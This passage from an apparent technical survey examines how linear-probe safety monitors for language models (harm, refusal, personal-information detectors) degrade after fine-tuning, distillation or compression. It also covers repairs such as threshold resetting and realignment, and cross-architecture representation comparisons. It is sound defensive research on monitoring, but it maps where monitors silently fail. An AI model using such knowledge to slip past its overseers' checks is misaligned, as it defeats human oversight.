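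Part of the difference comes from the AUROC scale. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The personal-information monitor started with a median AUROC of 0.848, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.45, and the refusal monitor started at 0.993, or about 3.46. If d′ fell by a fifth for both, AUROC would fall by 0.053 for the personal-information monitor and by only 0.018 for the refusal monitor, so only the personal-information monitor would count as having a big drop.

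The actual median changes, −0.089 and −0.005, correspond to losing roughly a third and a twelfth of the separation, respectively. So the personal-information monitor was more fragile, but the sevenfold gap in big drops probably overstates the difference.

AUROC can also understate how much a probe degrades at low false-alarm rates, which matter most. Duan measured the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For the harmfulness monitor, this share fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although AUROC fell by only 0.024. The estimate is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1 percent rate allows only one false alarm.

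Refusal monitors can't be assumed safe to keep after an update, because results differ between studies. Duan trained the refusal monitor on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". It stayed mostly intact even after fine-tuning that targeted refusal. Bakker and Louizos also trained their probes on XSTest, but they saw larger losses after refusal fine-tuning. How well a monitor holds up seems to depend on the details of the fine-tuning run as well as on what it monitors.

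A developer with many monitors may not have time to recheck them all, so Duan trained a predictor to rank them by how likely they were to fail. It used only information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and how well separated the classes were. When only 30 percent of the monitors could be rechecked, choosing them by this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large performance drops than simpler methods did. The advantage was small when the predictor was applied to a language model it hadn't been trained on, though Duan tested this on only two models.

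### How a probe can survive a 35-degree turn

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Marios Tsatsos, reports that probes can still work after heavier training than the small LoRA updates that broke so many. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger model R1. DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

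In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction turned by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the AUROC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts that Tsatsos hadn't used for training.

A direction that turns by 35 degrees keeps 82 percent of its length along the old one. If each class forms a round cloud of hidden states, a frozen probe also keeps 82 percent of the separation between the classes. In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09 standard deviations. Keeping 82 percent of that leaves 1.71, which predicts an AUROC of 0.886 for the frozen probe. The frozen probe scored 0.897, down from 0.908 on the original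 model.

As this example shows, the task can also be easier in the successor. In all eight successors, a new probe did better than the original probe had on the original model, which offset some of the loss from the rotation. In the distilled models, the frozen probes also kept somewhat more separation than the angle predicts, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this last pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models and didn't hold consistently in the chat versions.

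Tsatsos also constructed 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction. A large angle between the old and new safety directions is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has failed.

A probe might also keep working after an update because it relies on superficial cues that the new model still represents in much the same way. Such a probe may not detect harm well. On the second set of prompts, the original probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.64. For one of the four base models, the probe was barely better than a check for suspicious wording.

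### How false alarms can rise while AUROC stays the same

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 3. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1 percent of harmless prompts exceed. An update then adds 1 to every score. About 9 percent of harmless prompts now reach the threshold, because a prompt only needs to have scored 1.33 before the update.

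| Change to every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC is the same in every row because the scores stay in the same order. An update that multiplied every score by 1.5 would also preserve the order, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 6 percent because more harmless scores would reach the threshold of 2.33.

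Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens in 16 pairs of publicly released models, each a model and its successor. They trained probes on the older model to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and then used the same probe and threshold on the newer model. They used two sets of prompts for two of the pairs, which made 18 comparisons in all.

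The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell to less than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of the monitors would have failed by Duan's criteria. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-alarm rate, new divided by old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
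| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-trained version | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The last two rows use a different set of prompts from the others. Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random choices of the harmless prompts that set the threshold.)

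In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would raise the number flagged from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The monitor also caught more harmful prompts, as in the "add 1" row of the example. The update from Mistral chat v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, with results very close to the "subtract 1" row. The monitor now missed half of the harmful prompts it used to catch, although AUROC barely changed.

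False alarms roughly tripled after the Llama update, even though the two models seemed very similar, with a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer that Shire and Kim compared. A uniform shift of the hidden states doesn't affect CKA, but it can change every score from a probe.

These results depend somewhat on how precisely one can set a threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so even the old model can miss the target on new prompts. Shire and Kim tested whether the new models missed it by clearly more than the old ones would. At a 1 percent target, the new model did so in only two of the seven pairs, Mistral and Gemma. At 5 percent, where more prompts determine the threshold, it did so in six of the seven, including Llama-3.1, which had 1.8 times as many false alarms as Llama-3.

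Hardware differences can't explain the larger changes. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two kinds of graphics processor, the false-alarm rate stayed within 0.3 percent of its previous value at every layer. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe had the same problem, with at least twice as many false alarms after the update in seven of nine comparisons.

After an update, monitors are especially likely to wrongly flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the monitor flagged 5 percent of XSTest's safe prompts before chat training and 48 percent after. Tsatsos found a smaller increase with a different set of alarming but harmless prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones, even though the probes' ranking of prompts had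 barely changed.

### Which updates move the threshold?

Turning a base model into a chat model seems to be the riskiest step. In Shire and Kim's tests, false alarms at least doubled after this step for five of six models. They also doubled after the first supervised stage of OLMo-2's training. The four later stages tested, in OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, changed the false-alarm rate only by factors of 0.78 to 1.06.

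Two anonymous papers that Shire and Kim describe report similar results. *The base case* (2026) found that updates to an already post-trained model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to a base model did. *Fighting the drift* (2026) followed probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models and found that most of the gap between frozen and newly trained probes appeared after the supervised stage. Tsatsos also tested frozen probes on several models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. However, this was an easy test because the models' hidden states had hardly changed, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998 between old and new.

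The prompt format may explain some of this pattern. Shire and Kim gave plain text to the base models and their chat versions, but used the usual chat format for models that had already had chat training. They also averaged hidden states over the prompt. When they instead used the last position of the chat format, none of the nine updates in the second group doubled the false-alarm rate, and two cut it by at least half. They also chose the layers again for this test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the position. Still, the results show that a finding for one way of reading hidden states may not apply to another.

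The content of the training matters too. Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on either general instructions or the same number of safety examples. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target for general instructions and 21 times for safety data. Longer training didn't make the damage worse. With each number in the hidden state measured in standard deviations, the average harmless hidden state at the layer the monitor used had moved 51 units after safety training and 29 after general training.

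Nearly all of this movement was at right angles to the probe's direction. The cosine between the two was only 0.041 for safety data and −0.001 for general instructions. But the safety shift was 51 units long, so it still moved prompts about 2.1 units towards the harmful side, whereas the general shift moved them almost no distance in that direction. Shire and Kim think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side, though they ran each kind of training only once and don't claim to have shown the cause.

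Probe thresholds may also need checking after compression, even though quantisation had little effect on Duan's rankings. Shire and Kim describe a third anonymous paper, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), in which a harm probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after the researchers deleted two of every four weights. According to the paper, a probe can also keep its AUROC when the compressed model no longer refuses harmful requests. The probe tests only whether the model recognises a harmful request, and a model can recognise one without declining it.

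### Why the studies disagree about ranking

AUROC dropped sharply in more than 40 percent of Duan's fine-tuning cases, but in none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, and Tsatsos found almost no loss. The updates in those last two studies were mostly much larger than Duan's, so the different results are probably due to the monitors.

Duan's probes read only the final prompt token, at six fixed layers. The other two studies averaged over several tokens and chose the layer where the probe worked best on the old model. Choosing the layer this way seems to help, since AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers in Shire and Kim's study. Their probes also had a strong penalty on large weights. With a weaker penalty, the largest fall was 0.157. For the first supervised stage of OLMo-2, AUROC rose by 0.003 when they averaged over tokens but fell by 0.048 when they used the last position, although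 the layer and penalty also differed.

What a monitor detects also matters. Shire and Kim tested only for harmful prompts, and Tsatsos only for the distinction in XSTest, on which Duan's probes were also fairly stable. The personal-information monitor failed most often, but nobody has yet tried one with averaged tokens and a well-chosen layer, so we can't tell whether better design would have kept it working.

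### Checking a monitor with stored harmless prompts

A developer can catch most threshold failures by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, running them through the updated model, and counting how many the monitor flags. This needs no new labels. Shire and Kim tested this method in 156 comparisons across many layers of the models in their first group. It detected 94 percent of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly reported no failure in 89 percent of the rest. Checking for a large fall in AUROC detected only 2 percent of these failures.

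They also tried an estimate that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores and assumes the scores follow a bell curve. It did about as well, catching 92 percent of failures and clearing 90 percent of the other cases.

This works because the mean and standard deviation account for most of the change. In the second group of updates, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90 percent of 63 comparisons, versus 73 percent when they adjusted only the mean. Many of those comparisons were easy because the false-alarm rate had barely changed. In the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, adjusting both came that close in 77 percent and adjusting only the mean in 41 percent, so changes in the standard deviation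 matter as well as changes in the mean.

### Realigning the hidden states or re-setting the threshold

If the ranking is intact, the simplest repair is to reset the threshold so that 1 percent of the stored harmless prompts exceed it on the updated model. In Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2 percent of its target. But it doesn't restore the old detection rate. For Mistral-7B's chat version, the monitor caught 35 percent of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40 percent before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. In *The base case*, resetting the threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

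A new threshold can't repair a damaged ranking. To repair one, Duan used realignment, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a linear map A from the new hidden states to the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to Ah instead of the new hidden state h. Duan tested realignment in 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, or chosen at random, made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two models' hidden states.

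Duan counted a monitor as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard was lenient, since a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better. For personal information, realigned probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Realignment often fails to fix the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes, and kept the original threshold. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the hidden states, it was off by that much in 13. The ranking was good both before and after realignment, so their study doesn't test Duan's claim that realignment can restore a ranking.

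Ridge regression may have done poorly because its penalty makes the mapped hidden states vary less than the original ones. In the earlier example, shrinking every score by 10 percent would halve the false-alarm rate, to about 0.5 percent, without changing AUROC. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since Shire and Kim's advance prediction about how much the maps would shrink the scores was wrong.

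They also tested a repair that leaves the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. Before applying its weights, the probe subtracts a stored mean from each number in the hidden state and divides by a stored standard deviation. The repair recalculates both from the updated model. When half the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's training data, the false-alarm rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. With ordinary traffic, of which only 1 percent was harmful, it was 5 to 24 times the target. The original mean lay midway between the two classes. Recalculating it from prompts that are nearly all harmless puts the average harmless prompt where that midpoint used to be, much closer to the threshold.

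When an update has damaged both the ranking and the threshold, it makes sense to realign first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores, preferably with harmless prompts that weren't used to fit the map. In *Fighting the drift*, realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but it sometimes levelled off before matching the new probe and sometimes left the monitor worse than the frozen probe. A developer therefore needs some labelled harmful prompts to check whether realignment has worked, and may have to train a new probe if it hasn't.

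## How can networks with different architectures be compared?

The monitors in the previous section read the same layer, with the same width, in the old and new models. A successor with a new architecture may have no matching layer and no hidden states of the same size. Researchers can still compare the two models, but they have to work around each mismatch, and every workaround relies on an assumption.

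### What no longer corresponds

Networks with different architectures may not share coordinates, even if their hidden states have the same width. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. But when Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model to detect unsafe replies and applied them to the other, the average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. The usual solution is to compare input-by-input similarity matrices, as CKA and RSA do. This assumes that only the relations among inputs matter.

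These matrices have one row and one column per input, so they also work when the two networks have different widths. Procrustes distance needs equal widths, so one can either pad the narrower representation with columns of zeros, which preserves its distances and angles, or project the wider one onto its leading principal components. Projection relies on the discarded directions being unimportant, which they weren't in the BERT deletion test described earlier.

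If one network has 32 layers and the other has 80, layer 12 of the first has no obvious counterpart in the second. Researchers sometimes match layers by relative depth, which assumes that both networks do similar work at the same fraction of the way through. More often, they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which assumes that this score isn't due to chance.

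Models can also tokenize the same text differently, so a word may be one token in the old model and three in the new one. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens in a text gives one row per text in both models, but this assumes that the average preserves what distinguishes the texts.

Sometimes the networks take different kinds of input. An image encoder can't process text, so researchers who compare it with a language model use pictures and their captions as matching rows. This assumes that a picture and its caption carry the same content, although a caption leaves out most of what the picture shows.

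### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Networks with little in common often organise inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced their data. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that its prisoners see of real objects.

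Huh and colleagues' main measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), is the neighbour overlap described earlier, except that it divides the number of shared neighbours by k. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly were. They also compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

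"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for why different networks might converge on similar representations. The first, which is close to the contravariance principle, is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. The second is that larger networks can represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to be able to reach the same best solution. The third is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which leaves fewer for them to converge on. If the hypothesis is right, a successor could resemble its predecessor without inheriting anything from it. Updates can also reduce convergence. CLIP, a vision model that learned from captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, but fine-tuning it on image classification reduced that alignment.

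### How width and layer search inflate scores

Capable models tend to be wider and deeper than weak ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width and greater depth both raise similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence.

The effect of width comes from the chance level of CKA, which rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that width also inflates the score when two models have something in common. Suppose two models share half their variance, so their true CKA is 0.25. With 1,000 inputs and equal variance in all directions, the measured CKA would be about 0.63 for hidden states with 1,000 dimensions and 0.85 for those with 4,000. The measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs,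 whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

When networks are compared by their highest-scoring pair of layers, deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance because they have more pairs to search. Two 10-layer networks have 100 layer pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the scores are not independent and the real effect is smaller.

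### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same procedure would give if the two models had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, so that each input's hidden state in the first model is paired with a different input's in the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
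3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record its highest score.
4. Do this for a few hundred shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Put T and the shuffled scores in order and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold, τ.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Suppose two pairs of models both have a best CKA of 0.60, but the first pair is narrow and shallow and the second is wide and deep. The threshold might be 0.20 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. The calibrated scores would then be (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50 and (0.60 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.11, though a CKA of 1 would still give either pair a calibrated score of 1.

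Each shuffled run has to repeat the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. In simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper networks higher scores. The shuffling method works with any similarity measure, whereas debiased CKA corrects only CKA and only for width. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the reference set contains groups, such as several questions about the same document, the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

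### What remains of the convergence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures, with 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated a language model's ability with its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
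| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity with ability, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The trend in the neighbour-based measures hardly changed. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

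A version of CKA that gives weight only to very small distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

With only 1,024 pictures, though, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. The nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections. The overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Among millions of pictures, the vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption to that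 of another car of the same make.

Some fall is inevitable as the number of candidates for the ten nearest neighbours grows, and 0.008 is still far above chance. But the overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently, which would make even the "local" agreement that survived calibration coarse.

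They also found that the link between language ability and alignment levels off in more recent language models. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so the trend they found may not continue in newer ones.

### Scale or distance?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Aristotelian reading for a different reason. CKA is global and mKNN is local, but the two measures also differ in what they compare. CKA depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain why the trend survived under only one of them.

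To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with mKNN across the same 204 pairs was 0.968.

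They then required the distances to agree as well. They weighted each link or neighbour that the models shared by exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ here makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
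|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test has to give lower scores, so we can infer little from the decline alone. The better evidence is that scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that models converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

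The two groups agree about distances but disagree about whether any global structure converges. The spanning tree is weak evidence that it does. An input's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links. A high correlation with mKNN is therefore unsurprising. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. They also used the same 1,024 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to their results too.

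### Agreement on dogs and cars, disagreement on dogs

The same problem of broad categories appeared in a contest at a 2026 machine-learning workshop. Re-Align (2026) asked one group of entrants to find 20 vision models with the highest average CKA, and another to find 1,000 images on which a large set of models would have the lowest average CKA.

The winning entry in the second track, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and a few wild relatives. Broad categories such as dogs, cars and furniture dominate CKA, as code and prose did in the earlier example, and any competent classifier separates these categories. If every image shows a dog, the score depends only on how each model arranges dogs.

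Across about 141 models, the average CKA on these images was 0.446, compared with 0.607 for the entry in 72nd place. The entrants not only restricted the images to dogs but also used an optimiser to choose those on which models disagreed most, so the restriction doesn't explain the whole difference.

In the other track, the entrants' optimiser selected small convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than the vision transformers they had expected to be the most alike. These networks reached an average CKA of 0.759 in Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which reports both entries, suggests that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and represent only what the task requires. This conflicts with Huh and colleagues' idea that larger networks agree more. But the contest didn't test the explanation, and small convolutional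 networks may also be alike because their designs are similar.

### Relative representations

Similarity scores compare two models but can't be used to transfer a probe from one to the other. Luca Moschella and co-workers introduced relative representations, which make this possible. Each input is described by how similar its hidden state is to the hidden states of a fixed set of anchor inputs. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the width of the model, and the 17th number is always the similarity to the 17th anchor.

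The harmful request A from the first section had the hidden state (2, 1). Suppose the anchors are two inputs with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). The request is 27 degrees from the first and 63 degrees from the second. If the update rotates every hidden state by a quarter turn, the request moves to (−1, 2) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles are still 27 and 63 degrees. A probe that reads the angles would still work, but one that reads the coordinates would not. If the update instead stretches the second number tenfold, the angles become 79 and 11 degrees. The method therefore assumes that angles are roughly the same in the two models, which is a form of geometric stability.

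Bakker and Louizos use this idea to build monitors that work across language models. They join the hidden states from all of a model's layers into one long vector and measure its angle to each anchor's vector, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond across models. They train a linear probe on these angles in one model and apply it unchanged to another. The new model only has to process the anchors, which need no labels.

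The last column below shows the AUROC of probes from other models. When several source models were available, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that transferred best, without using labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Anchored probe trained on the target | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
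| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

(The knowledge questions are the versions with two possible answers.)

On maths, the probe does as well as an ordinary probe trained on the other model, even though it uses only the first 128 tokens of that model's solution. Transfer can also work between models of very different sizes. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on a model with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model.

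Anchors did not need to be matched exactly. Bakker and Louizos hid the anchors' identities and tried to match them across models from their distances alone. Only about 21 percent of the matches were right, but the probes kept more than 90 percent of their AUROC. The anchors may work mainly by placing an input in a broad region of meaning, which would fit the evidence that models agree on coarse structure.

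### Where anchored monitors fail

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which every transferred probe performed close to chance. A probe trained on that model did well, so the information was there. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer tended to be worse for models that answered fewer questions correctly.

The transferred probe for correct maths solutions failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. This might explain the failure, but the model also differs from the source models in other ways. Probes for knowledge questions did transfer to it, so the transfer of one probe to a model doesn't guarantee that others will transfer too.

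Safety monitors were also unreliable on models outside the original group. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails results were even lower for Gemma and GPT-OSS, but the new models gave so few unsafe replies that these estimates are very uncertain.

Transfer could also depend on direction. On BeaverTails, a probe from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but a probe from Mistral had only 0.429 on Llama. A score such as CKA is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

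AUROC somewhat overstates how well the transferred probes would work in use. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, an anchored maths probe trained on the target identified 49 percent of correct solutions, and a transferred one identified 39 percent. Even this comparison uses a new threshold for each model. Given how often thresholds failed in Shire and Kim's much smaller updates, a developer should expect to reset them.

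### Anchored monitors after quantisation and fine-tuning

The same method can protect a monitor when the architecture stays the same, as in the tests of quantisation and refusal fine-tuning that Bakker and Louizos ran on Qwen2.5 models. Quantisation cost the anchored probes that combined six layers less than 0.005 of AUROC. These were the losses after fine-tuning, as ranges over LoRA and QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples:

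| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The combined probes lost far less, but anchoring may not be the main reason. In the larger model, anchored probes on a single layer generally did worse than ordinary ones. Combining layers could account for much of the benefit. A fair test would compare the combined anchored probe with an ordinary probe on the same six layers. The combined probes also started at an AUROC of at least 0.993, and a high starting score makes losses look smaller, as it did for Duan's refusal monitor.

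This experiment also used anchors differently, comparing the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the anchors' hidden states from the original model. That comparison makes sense only if the two models still share coordinates. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model, which a new architecture would require, gave mixed results. For Qwen2.5-3B with 512 examples, it raised the loss from 0.033 to 0.058 with QLoRA and from 0.036 to 0.065 with LoRA.

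### Continuity between an old model and its successor

A high score between an old model and a successor with a new architecture shows that they group the reference inputs in similar ways, but unrelated models can also score highly, so the score alone doesn't show that the successor inherited anything. A developer can test for inheritance by also comparing the old model with an unrelated model of similar ability to the successor, using the same inputs and calibration. If the successor scores no higher than the unrelated model, its similarity to the old model probably comes from general competence or similar training data.

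A low score is also ambiguous. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplicated features alone can drive linear CKA towards zero between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two models both represent two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One stores the first feature in ten neurons and the second in one, and the other does the reverse. Their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.2, although they represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, raise a related concern about superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. If two networks mix the same features differently, a measure that compares neurons might miss what they have in common.

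Scores of this kind can't establish what a hidden state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, correlations alone can't determine whether it means "dog" and sometimes misrepresents a fox as a dog, or means "dog or fox at dusk". Two models could respond alike to every reference input and still respond differently to a new kind of input.

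For a monitor, it is more useful to compare how the two models represent the specific property it detects. If an anchored probe from the old model works on labelled examples from the successor, the successor organises that one property in a compatible way. This test requires labelled examples from the successor, and so does training a new probe if the old one fails.

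## If one module is replaced, what does a working connection to the rest of the network show?

The output of a network can be written as h(m(f(x))), where m is the module to be replaced, f is the part of the network before it and h is the part after it. Replacing m with a new module m′ does not change f(x). The outputs of the two modules, m(f(x)) and m′(f(x)), have the same role in the network, so one can compare them. States inside the new module may have no counterpart in the old one, especially if the two have different designs.

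If the later part of the network still works with the new module, perhaps after a small correction, the new module may represent its inputs much as the old one did. Researchers have tested this inference with a method called model stitching.

### How model stitching works

Model stitching joins the early part of one network, the sender, to the late part of another, the receiver. Both parts stay frozen, and only a small joining layer T between them is trained. T is usually an affine map (linear plus a shift). In image networks, where a hidden state is a grid of positions, T is often a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position. T has to be simple because a powerful layer could solve the task by itself.

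There are two main ways to train the connection. Here, s(x) is the sender's state, r(x) is the state the receiver's own early part would have produced, and y is the correct answer.

- Task-loss matching minimises the error of the final output, L(h(T(s(x))), y).
- Direct matching ignores the output and minimises the distance ‖T(s(x)) − r(x)‖. This is the same kind of fit as the realignment of monitors.

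The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy relative to the receiver's own.

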